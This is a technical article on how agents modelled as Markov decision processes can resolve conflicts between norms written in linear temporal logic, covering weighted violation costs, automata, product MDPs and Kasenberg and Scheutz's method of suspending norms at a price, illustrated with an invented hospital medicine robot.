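# Norm conflict resolution for agents in Markov decision processes

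## The problem of choosing among violations under uncertainty

Norm conflict resolution is the problem of deciding what an agent, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software, should do when it cannot keep every rule that applies to it. An artificial agent usually faces this problem under uncertainty. It knows only how likely each action is to lead to each result, so it may have to compare a certain but minor breach of one rule with a slight chance of a serious breach of another. Work on this problem draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, for ways to write rules as formulas. It also uses the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of acting under uncertainty, which comes from planning and reinforcement learning. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) combined the two approaches in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, and knew of no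 earlier work that expressed moral and social norms in temporal logic for such a model.

### The model and the language

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $U$, a list of the actions available in each state, an initial state $s_0$ and a transition function $T$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For instance, a hospital robot that turns into a hall at a junction may reach the ward with probability 0.996 and bump into someone with probability 0.004. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Most MDPs also have a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or transitions for the agent to accumulate. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave it out because norms guide the agent's choices instead.

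A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, such as turning into the hall at the junction. A more general kind bases the choice on the whole history of states and actions. Norms often require this, since whether the robot may enter a ward can depend on whether it went through disinfection an hour ago, which its present position does not show. Automata that run alongside the MDP can supply the missing memory. Once a designer fixes the policy, only chance is left to determine what happens, so every policy has a definite probability of producing any given kind of sequence of events.

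To connect the model with rules, a labelling function attaches to each state the set of basic propositions that are true in it. A state in which the robot is behind schedule and inside a closed-off passage has the label {*late*, *restricted*}. A run of the robot then becomes a sequence of such sets, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing sequences of this sort. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

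- $X\varphi$, "next": $X\,\textit{doorOpen}$ is true if the door is open one step from now.
- $F\varphi$, "eventually": $F\,\textit{delivered}$ is true if the medicine arrives now or at some later step.
- $G\varphi$, "always": $G\,\neg\textit{collision}$ is true if no collision happens now or at any later step.
- $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$, "until": $\neg\textit{moving}\;U\;\textit{doorOpen}$ is true if the robot stands still until the door opens.

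Under the usual definition, which *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) also uses, "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$" requires $\varphi_2$ to hold at some step and $\varphi_1$ to hold at every step before it. A robot that waits forever at a door that never opens therefore does not satisfy "wait until the door opens". "Eventually $\varphi$", written $F\varphi$, is short for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$", written $G\varphi$, is short for $\neg F\neg\varphi$. Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but a delivery round ends, so some methods use the finite version, LTLf.

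Kasenberg and Scheutz represent a norm as a pair $\langle w,\varphi\rangle$, where $\varphi$ is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) and $w$ is a positive number for how much the formula matters. The formula contains no operator meaning "ought"; the agent ought to make $\varphi$ true because $\varphi$ is on its list of norms. This keeps planning tractable but reduces expressive power. In *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg (2018) concedes that LTL without explicit deontic operators is not enough for complex reasoning about duties.

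### A robot with medicine

In a simple example, a robot has to carry medicine to a ward under three norms. Norm A is not to hit a person, with a weight of 1000 per collision. Norm B is to deliver on time, with a weight of 2 for each minute late. Norm C is to stay out of a restricted corridor, with a weight of 1 for each minute inside. If one step of the model lasts a minute, the formulas are $G\,\neg\textit{collision}$, $G\,\neg\textit{late}$ and $G\,\neg\textit{restricted}$. The robot can wait before it sets out, take the restricted corridor, or go at once through a busy hall. All the numbers are invented.

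| Option | Chance of a collision (A) | Minutes late (B) | Minutes in the restricted corridor (C) | Expected weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Corridor | 0.001 | 0 | 6 | 0.001 × 1000 + 6 × 1 = 7 |
| Hall | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 × 1000 = 4 |

An agent that minimises expected weighted cost takes the hall. Over a thousand deliveries, that means about four collisions. Taking the corridor would mean about one collision and a hundred hours in a place where the robot should not be. Waiting would mean no collisions but would delay medicine by about 83 hours in total. These totals make the choice of the hall look less comfortable than the 4 in the last column does.

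The choice also depends on the weight $w$ given to each collision, which somebody had to make up. The penalty is $0.004w$ for the hall, $0.001w + 6$ for the corridor and 10 for waiting. The hall has the lowest penalty only when $w$ is below 2000. The corridor has the lowest between 2000 and 4000, and above 4000 the robot should wait.

Other ways of judging the options change the choice even when the weights stay the same. If norm A ranks strictly above the rest (a lexicographic order), the robot waits, since only waiting has no chance of a collision. Conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, can also favour another option over the hall. A designer might instead require the robot to avoid collisions with probability at least 0.999 and minimise cost within that limit. The hall fails this requirement, and the robot takes the corridor because its cost is 7, compared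 with 10 for waiting. Makarova and Abbas use constraints of this kind and admit that the exact threshold can look arbitrary. They reply that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable in use.

### What counts as a conflict

Philosophers had a definition of conflict long before anyone applied it to robots. Lou Goble, in his chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), gives the example of Ada, who promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon and whose committee has an important meeting at the same hour. She ought to do each, she could do either, and she cannot do both. In symbols, with $O$ for "it ought to be that" and $\Diamond$ for "it is possible that":

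$$\textit{Conflict}(\varphi,\psi) \;\leftrightarrow\; O\varphi \wedge O\psi \wedge \neg\Diamond(\varphi\wedge\psi)$$

Three duties can conflict even if any two of them can be fulfilled together. Some conflicts are also easy to decide. If the meeting is trivial and the boy has looked forward to the circus for weeks, Ada knows what to do, although she still fails to do something she ought to have done. Goble calls such a conflict resolvable.

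When outcomes depend on chance, "possible" has to be defined differently. Kasenberg defines a norm conflict as a situation in which the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms at once. This differs from Goble's definition in that a single norm can be enough. Suppose a cleaning robot's only norm is to keep every room clean at all times, in a house where someone keeps making messes. This is a conflict under Kasenberg's definition but not under Goble's, which requires that the agent be able to do each of the required things individually.

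Under Kasenberg's test, the medicine robot is not in conflict when it sets out, because taking the hall lets it keep all three norms with probability 0.996. Conflict can arise in two ways. If the hospital closes the hall for repairs, waiting is certain to break norm B and taking the corridor is certain to break norm C, so the conflict exists before the robot moves and a planner can settle the trade-off in advance. If the hall is open and the robot takes it, the improbable collision may happen, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call an "unlucky" transition. $G\,\neg\textit{collision}$ is then false whatever the robot does next, so no policy can keep all the norms. It would be absurd for the robot to disregard its norms after that, since it can still deliver on time and avoid hitting a second person. A policy specifies what to do in this situation because it covers even the states that the robot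 will probably never reach, whereas a fixed list of moves that assumes all goes well does not.

These cases also show why the most obvious objective, maximising the probability of satisfying every norm, fails. Algorithms already existed for maximising the probability that an MDP satisfies an LTL formula, and one could apply them by joining all the norms into one formula with "and". But when the best achievable probability is zero, every policy achieves it, so, as Kasenberg and Scheutz observe, the method gives no basis for choosing between policies. With the hall closed, a five-minute delay and a five-hour delay score the same. Even when the probability is above zero, the method counts a minute in the wrong corridor and an injured patient as the same failure.

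### What deontic logic and learned rewards each lack

Logicians met the difficulty first, and in a sharper form, because standard deontic logic rules out conflicts entirely. In this logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and at least one ideal world is assumed to exist. If Ada ought to be at the circus and ought to be at the meeting, then she is at both in every ideal world, which is impossible if she can't attend both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* label one of the logic's axioms, $O\varphi \rightarrow \neg O\neg\varphi$, "No Conflicts". *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (Goble, 2009) opens with the mismatch between this logic and everyday life, where conflicts seem common.

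One could delete the axiom to allow conflicts, but normative explosion then follows whenever $OA$ and $O\neg A$ both hold.

1. If each of two things is obligatory, so is doing both (the principle of aggregation). Hence $O(A\wedge\neg A)$.
2. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Hence $A\wedge\neg A$ entails $B$, for any $B$ at all.
3. Whatever an obligatory thing entails is itself obligatory (the principle of inheritance). Hence $OB$.

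A robot with one instruction to deliver the medicine and another not to deliver it would thus have a duty to run people over. Blocking the derivation requires rejecting one of its steps, but Goble shows in a handbook chapter that each step is useful. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight. Surely he ought to perform alternative service, but without aggregation that conclusion no longer follows. A natural compromise is to allow aggregation only when the two duties are compatible, but if inheritance remains unrestricted, any conflict then makes everything *possible* obligatory, which is hardly better. In a 2009 article, Goble judges the earlier proposals inadequate by three criteria and offers a logic that meets them, so explosion is not a reason to give up on logic.

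But a logic that can tolerate a conflict does not necessarily determine which duty should give way. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat these as separate requirements, with one mechanism to keep an inconsistency from spreading and another to decide what to do. Some logics do provide the second. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, consider a sister who once said "Do not help me cook" and now asks for help with the vegetables. In their calculus, the later statement defeats the earlier one where the two conflict. Other systems prefer the more specific norm or the one with the higher authority behind it. Such rules work well when the norms contradict each other. The medicine robot's norms are all in force and conflict only because of the building and the probabilities involved, and no rule about recency or authority can weigh a 0.001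 chance of a collision against a five-minute delay.

Kasenberg's broader complaint that logical methods generally assume a deterministic world was fair in 2018 but now needs some qualification. Makarova and Abbas translate an MDP into a branching tree of possible histories, the kind of model on which their deontic logic is interpreted. They then compute policies that satisfy a constraint written in that logic, though they say they are "not (yet) concerned with normative conflicts". *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) lets norms depend on what agents believe and recommends the action whose violations are least severe.

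The other older approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes people's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. This approach can handle uncertainty, but it combines all the reasons for or against an action into one number. Suppose an algorithm watched hospital porters and arrived at values of −10, −7 and −4 for waiting, the corridor and the hall. These values give the same ranking as the table, but they don't show that six of the corridor's seven points are for trespassing and one is for the risk of a collision. If the hospital later opens the corridor to robots, an engineer who has only the −7 does not know how much to take away. The robot also can't explain to a nurse who complains which rule it broke or for what purpose. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider this the central defect, because a policy learned from reward does not represent norms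 and so cannot show what the normative alternatives were.

A single reward may also be unable to express every norm. Makarova and Abbas describe a home care robot that has to help with a shower, breakfast and medication. The quickest order may clash with the expectations that breakfast usually comes after the shower and that medication comes after breakfast, except on fasting days. They think it is very hard to design a reward that balances speed against these expectations, and they cite results showing that a scalar reward of the usual kind cannot capture some common goals. Their method expresses the mission as a reward and the norms as a formula.

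Kasenberg and Scheutz keep the formulas and the probabilities and add a weighted penalty for violating each norm. Their planner sums these penalties into one number, much as a reward would, but each term belongs to a norm that a person can read and has a weight that a person can dispute.

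## How a temporal norm becomes something a planner can count

To penalize a robot for breaking a norm, a planner has to detect the violation. A temporal formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states, but an MDP planner computes the value of one state at a time. It therefore needs a record, attached to each state, of each norm's status so far, which automata provide.

### From formula to automaton

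A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each current state and input. Here the inputs are the labels of the successive MDP states. The automaton for the norm "always, if a person is near, be slow", $G(\textit{near}\rightarrow\textit{slow})$, needs only two states, *kept* and *broken*. It starts in *kept* and stays there until it reads a label that contains *near* but not *slow*. It then moves to *broken* and stays there whatever labels follow.

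A real robot takes time to brake, so a designer may prefer "always, if a person is near, be slow one step later", $G(\textit{near}\rightarrow X\,\textit{slow})$. This norm needs three states. The automaton starts in *free*, and a label with *near* moves it to *due*. From *due*, a label without *slow* leads to *broken*. A label with *slow* leads back to *free*, or to *due* again if someone is still near. Here are both automata on the same five steps:

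| Step | Label | "Be slow at once" | "Be slow one step later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | kept | free |
| 2 | {*near*, *slow*} | kept | due |
| 3 | {*slow*} | kept | free |
| 4 | {*near*} | broken | due |
| 5 | {*near*, *slow*} | broken | due |

The robot breaks the stricter norm at step 4. Whether it keeps the more lenient one depends on whether there is a step 6. If the run ends at step 5, LTLf applies and the formula is false, because $X$ requires a next step. An automaton for finite sequences accepts a run that ends in one of its final states, and here only *free* is final.

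An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance has to depend on which states recur forever. A deterministic Rabin automaton has a list of pairs $(L,K)$ of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $L$ only finitely often and $K$ infinitely often. The braking norm needs only one pair, with $L=\{\textit{broken}\}$ and $K=\{\textit{free},\textit{due}\}$. This condition matters more for a norm such as "visit the pharmacy again and again", $GF\,\textit{pharmacy}$, because no finite stretch of behavior can satisfy or break it. Software can translate any LTL formula into a Rabin automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula.

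### Running the automaton alongside the MDP

The product MDP pairs each state $s$ of the original model with a state $q$ of the automaton. The agent has the same actions as before, and the probabilities are also the same, except that the automaton has to follow the labels:

$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,\mathcal{L}(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

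Here $\mathcal{L}(s')$ is the label of the new state. Suppose the medicine robot is at the junction and has not hit anyone, so the automaton for norm A is in *kept*. If the robot turns into the hall, it moves to (ward, *kept*) with probability 0.996 and to (collision, *broken*) with probability 0.004. If it reaches the ward after a collision, the state is (ward, *broken*) rather than (ward, *kept*), although the robot is in the same place. A policy that assigns one action to each pair can therefore depend on the past. To follow such a policy, the robot only has to store the current automaton state and update it at each step.

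This construction needs a deterministic automaton. In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) point out that nondeterministic Büchi automata, which other planners had used, do not directly yield a product MDP. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and the right one can depend on random outcomes that have not yet occurred.

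### Planning for the highest probability of success

Ding and colleagues wanted a robot to carry out an LTL task with the highest possible probability when both its movements and what it finds in each place are uncertain. Their solution depends on accepting end components. An end component is a set of product states, with a set of permitted actions for each, such that an agent using only those actions can get from any state in the set to any other and can never leave. It is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains no state from $L$ and at least one from $K$. Once inside, an agent that keeps cycling through the permitted actions will, with probability 1, visit every state in the component infinitely often and so satisfy the formula.

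This turns a question about infinite sequences into one about reaching a set of states. Let $B$ be the union of all accepting end components and $x_p$ the highest probability of reaching $B$ from product state $p$. Then $x_p=1$ inside $B$, and $x_p=0$ wherever $B$ is out of reach. A linear program finds the remaining values:

$$\min \sum_p x_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_p \ge \sum_{t} T^{\times}(p,a,t)\,x_t \;\text{ for every available action } a$$

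The constraints make $x_p$ at least as large as the chance of success under each action, and minimising $x_p$ makes it equal to the largest of those chances. The policy then uses an action that attains that largest chance.

In the paper's example, a robot collects surveillance tasks at one place in a building. With probability 0.4, the task is to watch for an event in region 9, where the robot sees it on only 80% of visits. Otherwise, the task is to watch for an event in region 7, where the robot always sees it. The robot may not collect a new task until it has finished the old one, and it must keep collecting tasks forever. The MDP has 15 states and the Rabin automaton has 52, so their product has 780.

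The method suits a single task but not a set of norms that may conflict. When no policy can keep every norm, the agent cannot reach an accepting end component, so all policies tie at $x_p=0$. Ding and colleagues note that the planner can choose actions arbitrarily in such states. That is reasonable for a surveillance task that has already failed, but for the medicine robot it means that after one collision any behavior counts as optimal, including a second collision.

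The method also goes wrong when the agent can still satisfy every norm. The medicine robot's chance of keeping all three norms is 0.996 in the hall and 0 otherwise, so the planner selects the hall, although it is the most dangerous option for people. Minimising expected weighted cost also selected the hall, but with a weight of 1000 per collision, the robot would switch to the corridor once the chance of a collision in the hall exceeded 0.007. A planner that maximises the probability of perfect compliance would stay with the hall even at a collision chance of 0.9, because the hall would still offer a 0.1 chance of perfect compliance and the other options would offer none. Kasenberg and Scheutz keep the automata and the product but let the agent suspend a norm for a step by incurring a penalty.

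### Whether a formula about events can be a norm

A more basic objection is that LTL describes what happens, whereas a norm concerns what ought to happen. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that obligations differ from other constraints because an agent can violate one without making the system inconsistent. Sometimes the agent can make amends, and the law then still treats the situation as legal, though less than ideal.

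Governatori's test case is a fictional privacy act. It forbids collecting personal information ($A$) without a court order ($C$), excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the data before accessing it ($B$), and forbids collecting medical information ($D$) unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal data unread. The destruction excuses the first offence, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

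He then translates the act into LTL, using $G$ for prohibitions. Deontic logic typically defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, and $\neg G\neg A$ is equivalent to $FA$, so $F$ expresses permission. "If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical collection" becomes $G\neg A\rightarrow G\neg D$. In the story $A$ did happen, so $G\neg A$ is false and the conditional is true whether or not $D$ happens. The other formulas are also true, so the illegal course of action counts as compliant.

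In reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They use no operator for obligation or permission and simply describe the runs that violate the act:

$$F\big(\neg C\wedge(D\vee(A\wedge\neg FB))\big)$$

The first formula describes runs in which, at some point and without a court order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it. Two more formulas describe the fully compliant runs and those with only excused violations, and every run satisfies exactly one of the three. Governatori anticipated this kind of approach. He concedes that his paradox defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself, but he considers it useless to work back from the compliant runs to a formula, since people must already have done the legal reasoning. This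 is a fair objection to the work involved, but the formula is just as accurate as an input to a planner.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no LTL operator can express "ought" if it must be true of exactly the runs that comply. Suppose there were such an operator, and take a run that complies with "$p$ is obligatory". The operator is true on that run. Its negation, "$p$ is not obligatory", is a permission, and since nobody can violate a permission, the run complies with that too. The operator and its negation would then both be true, which is a contradiction. LTL can still pick out the runs that comply with an obligation. For example, $G(q\rightarrow p)$ is true of exactly the runs that obey "when $q$, $p$ is obligatory". Its negation is true of the runs that violate this obligation, and does not express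 a permission.

They also automate part of the legal reasoning. For every possible label, a theorem prover for a deontic logic with exceptions checks whether some duty is in force and unfulfilled, and the resulting formula requires the agent to avoid the labels where this is so. The running time is exponential in the number of propositions, but the procedure runs only once, before training. Norms about actions are harder to express because labels describe only states. In a game where a merchant gathers resources in a forest, "do not cut wood from this tree" becomes "do not be at a tree now and at wood in the next step", which also forbids walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood already lies.

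A single formula for a whole set of norms also handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. The standard example is "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently". A strict formula that requires full compliance already rules out all killing, so the duty to kill gently adds nothing. A weaker formula that accepts a violation if the agent obeys the fallback duty permits any number of gentle killings. Neufeld and colleagues gave their merchant a duty to avoid dangerous areas and a fallback duty to surrender its goods if bandits attacked there. Under the strict formula, the merchant could not leave home, because the only way out led through danger. The weaker formula let it walk through both dangerous areas, including one it could have avoided.

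### One violation formula for each norm

The solution is to give each norm its own formula, which is true exactly when the agent has broken that norm. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) obtains these violation specifications by negating the formulas for compliance. This follows Alan Ross Anderson's idea, published in 1958, that an obligation is something whose neglect brings a sanction. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) uses the same formulas, and both papers attach a punishment to each formula. In the table, $\beta$ is the condition that brings the norm into force, $\alpha$ is what the norm concerns and $\delta$ is a deadline. The medicine robot's extra norms are invented.

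| Type | Content | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | When $\beta$, $\alpha$ at the same step | $F(\beta\wedge\neg\alpha)$ | Be slow when a person is near: $F(\textit{near}\wedge\neg\textit{slow})$ |
| Maintenance obligation | From $\beta$ on, $\alpha$ at every step until $\delta$ | $F(\beta\wedge(\neg\delta\;U\;\neg\alpha))$ | Keep the box locked from loading until arrival: $F(\textit{loaded}\wedge(\neg\textit{arrived}\;U\;\neg\textit{locked}))$ |
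| Achievement obligation | After $\beta$, $\alpha$ at least once before $\delta$ | $F(\beta\wedge(\neg\alpha\;U\;\delta))$ | Once dispatched, deliver before noon: $F(\textit{dispatched}\wedge(\neg\textit{delivered}\;U\;\textit{noon}))$ |
| Permission as an exception | $\alpha$, forbidden when $\beta_1$, is allowed if $\beta_2$ also holds | $F(\alpha\wedge\beta_1\wedge\beta_2)$ | The restricted corridor is open in an emergency: $F(\textit{restricted}\wedge\textit{emergency})$ |

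The "until" operator settles some borderline cases that the English wording leaves open. The box must still be locked at the step when the robot arrives. A delivery at exactly noon is too late, but if the run ends before noon, the robot has not broken the norm even if it never delivered anything. The formula for a permission becomes true when the agent uses the exception, not when it commits a breach, and a planner then cancels the penalty that the general ban would impose at the same moment.

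These formulas all begin with "eventually", so once true they stay true. The automaton enters its final state and remains there, so it can't record a second collision. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the norm stays in force and a box left open for ten minutes causes further violations. They also add the agent's current action to each label, so a norm can forbid an action directly and the merchant can walk past wood without being recorded as cutting it.

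### Putting "ought" over policies instead

Another response to Governatori's objection is to keep an explicit operator for "ought" and define it by what good policies achieve. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) does this in a logic called expected act utilitarianism. An agent ought to see to it that $\varphi$ if every policy that maximises its expected reward guarantees $\varphi$. Since little is certain in an MDP, $\varphi$ is usually a statement about probability, such as "the chance of never entering the playground is at least 0.75". An earlier version of the logic considered only the best action at the present moment, so it missed duties that the agent fulfils only by acting well over many steps.

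Suppose the medicine robot's reward is the negative of its weighted cost. The hall is then optimal, so the robot ought to ensure at least a 0.99 chance of avoiding a collision. It has no duty to ensure a 0.999 chance, since the hall gives only 0.996. If the weight of a collision rises from 1000 to 3000, the corridor becomes optimal, and the robot has a duty to ensure a 0.999 chance and a duty to enter the restricted corridor. "Ought" in this sense depends entirely on the reward, so a badly chosen reward produces bad duties.

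Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the logic to find such mistakes. A designer writes down a duty for the agent, and an algorithm computes the optimal policy, deletes the actions that policy doesn't take from the model and checks whether the required statement is true of what remains. Each reported check of this kind took 21 to 25 seconds on a model of a pole balancing on a cart, which has 50,000 states and over three million transitions. If the check fails, a second algorithm changes the policy without changing the reward function. They tried it on a drone that flies to a hospital in high wind, where the quickest route passes over a playground. The algorithm raised the probability of avoiding the playground whenever it was below 0.75 and improved the expected reward whenever it was above. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120. Makarova and Abbas describe this kind of problem as maximising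 two value functions at once, one of which is only implicit in the duty.

This approach gives a precise meaning to "ought", but it requires every duty to hold at its stated probability, so it cannot choose between duties that cannot all be met. The drone example also shows that a policy can earn less without an automaton. In one variant, the drone could fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40 because it chose its actions by position alone and could not switch to the shorter route after the inspection.

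### What the memory costs

A product MDP would let the drone remember the inspection, but it would have more states. In the worst case, the size of the Rabin automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Ding and colleagues state the bound in terms of the number of propositions and add that for many formulas the growth is exponential or lower in practice. Designers can shrink the automaton by removing transitions for labels that never occur in the building. Finding the end components takes time at most quadratic in the size of the product, and solving the linear program takes polynomial time, so the size of the product is the main limit.

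With a separate automaton for each norm, the state space is $Q_1\times\dots\times Q_n\times S$, so the numbers of states multiply. A punctual obligation whose automaton resets after each violation adds no states, because the automaton doesn't need to track history. A norm with a deadline, such as an achievement obligation, has to record whether the deadline is pending, which doubles the size of the product. Ten achievement obligations in a building with 1,000 positions can require about a million states.

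## Suspending a norm at a price

The automaton for "never hit a person" cannot leave the *broken* state, so it stops being useful to a planner after one collision. Kasenberg and Scheutz address this by letting the agent leave a time step out of a norm's record. The agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight for each step it leaves out. The automaton's state does not change on that step, and the norm still applies to later steps.

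### Skipping steps when nothing is left to chance

The idea comes from motion planning for cars. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tumova, Hall and colleagues, 2013) considers a robot that cannot reach its goal without temporarily breaking a rule such as "always stay in the right lane". Its algorithm finds a motion that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest time. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extends the approach to vehicles that move continuously and have a limited turning circle.

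To measure how badly a drive breaks a rule, Reyes Castro and colleagues divide it into stretches and delete stretches until the remainder obeys the rule. The "level of unsafety" is the cheapest way of doing this:

$$\lambda=\min_{I}\sum_{i\in I} d_i\,\varpi$$

Here $I$ is a set of stretches whose deletion leaves a sequence that the rule's automaton accepts, $d_i$ is the duration of stretch $i$, and $\varpi$ is the rule's weight. If a car spends four seconds in the wrong lane to pass a stalled van, and the rule's weight is 1, the level is 4. The planner adds the levels of rules of equal rank and compares the totals rank by rank.

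In one simulation, two obstacles some distance apart blocked the right lane. With rules against driving on the sidewalk and in the wrong direction, the simulated car returned to its own lane between the obstacles. Reyes Castro and colleagues then added a rule against crossing the dotted center line, with a penalty of 10 per crossing. The car now stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both obstacles, for a total of 84.1, compared with the 87.4 its earlier route would have scored. They also ran the planner on a golf cart at about 10 km/h on a Singapore campus, where it moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and came back.

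Deleting steps measures a violation more finely than counting broken rules does. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes a planner that earns a reward for each formula the robot satisfies in full, so it loses the same reward whether the robot spends a second or an hour in the wrong lane.

In all of this work, the outcome of each move is known, so the planner can choose a path and the steps to delete at the same time, much like finding the shortest route on a map. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the technique "weighted skipping" and adapt it to infinite sequences and to MDPs, where the agent cannot determine in advance which steps to delete. *Probabilistic Least-violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (2018), from KTH in Sweden, separately extends Tumova's work to environments with uncertain properties.

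### Keep or suspend

Each norm's Rabin automaton now reads a second input along with each label $\sigma$. This is the agent's norm action $\tilde a$, which is either *keep* or *suspend*:

$$\delta^{C}(q,(\sigma,\tilde a))=\begin{cases}\delta(q,\sigma) & \text{if } \tilde a=\textit{keep},\text{ at a cost of } 0\\ q & \text{if } \tilde a=\textit{suspend},\text{ at a cost of } w\end{cases}$$

Suppose the medicine robot bumps into someone. If it keeps norm A at that step, the automaton moves to *broken* and stays there. If it suspends norm A, it incurs a cost of 1000 and the automaton remains in *kept*. A second collision would add another 1000, so the robot still has a reason to avoid one. Each minute late or in the restricted corridor also counts as one suspension. The robot's original weighted costs of 10, 7 and 4 are therefore expected suspension costs, except that Kasenberg and Scheutz also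 discount future costs.

With $n$ norms, and with $\tilde a_{i,t}=1$ if the agent suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 if it keeps it, the violation cost of an infinite course of events is

$$\textit{Viol}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\tilde a_{i,t}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Without discounting, suspending a norm forever would carry an infinite penalty, and the agent could not compare two policies with infinite penalties. With $\gamma=0.99$, suspending a norm of weight 1 forever carries a total penalty of $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

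*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), a follow-up paper, defines the same quantity without mentioning automata. The violation cost of a norm is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to delete for the norm to hold in the steps that remain. This is the golf cart's level of unsafety, with discounted time steps instead of durations.

### Planning over the product

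With $n$ norms, a state of the product MDP is a list $(s,q_1,\dots,q_n)$, and an action consists of one physical action and one norm action per norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz add a dummy state before the initial one so that the agent can suspend a norm at the first step, for instance if a room is already dirty when the robot starts.

The planner first finds the accepting end components of this product, the regions in which an agent can stay forever and satisfy every formula. Such regions can exist even when the norms conflict, because suspension lets the agent satisfy the formulas on only the steps it has not deleted. The agent incurs a penalty for the steps it deletes.

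Within each region, the planner computes the lowest expected violation cost from every state by value iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly updates each state's cost from the costs of its possible successors until the values converge. This can go wrong with norms that require something to recur. Suppose the medicine robot must visit the pharmacy again and again, $GF\,\textit{pharmacy}$, and can only get there through the restricted corridor. Each trip incurs a cost under norm C, while staying on the ward incurs none, because at no particular moment has the robot failed to visit the pharmacy "eventually". The policy with the lowest computed cost therefore puts the visit off forever, even though this makes the formula false.

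Kasenberg and Scheutz offer two repairs. The first is to take a lowest-cost action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise pick at random from the actions that the region permits, so that the agent visits every state in the region infinitely often. However, some permitted actions are acceptable only because the agent can suspend a norm at a cost, and the random choice may pick one of these. They prefer the second repair, which is to delete all but the lowest-cost actions and look for accepting end components in what is left. An agent that keeps using all the remaining actions inside such a "meta-AMEC" will satisfy the formulas at the lowest cost. This works if the pharmacy visit has no cost, because going and staying then have equal costs and both remain after the deletion. If every visit has a cost, it does not work, and the planner has to fall back on random actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz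 report that meta-AMECs were sufficient in every domain they tried.

A second round of value iteration covers the states outside these regions. States inside start from the costs already computed, and all others start from the maximum, $\sum_i w_i/(1-\gamma)$, which is the cost of suspending every norm forever. States that cannot reach any accepting region keep that maximum, so the agent avoids them. This gives each state a set of actions that tie for the lowest cost. If there are several, another algorithm can choose among them to pursue a lower-priority goal or reward.

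In the follow-up paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz write the calculation as one equation:

$$V(s,q,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\min_{\tilde a\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big[\sum_{i} w_i\tilde a_i+\gamma\min_{a'}V(s',q',a')\Big]$$

Here $q$ stands for the states of all the automata and $q'$ for their states after the norm actions. States that cannot reach an accepting region again have the maximum cost.

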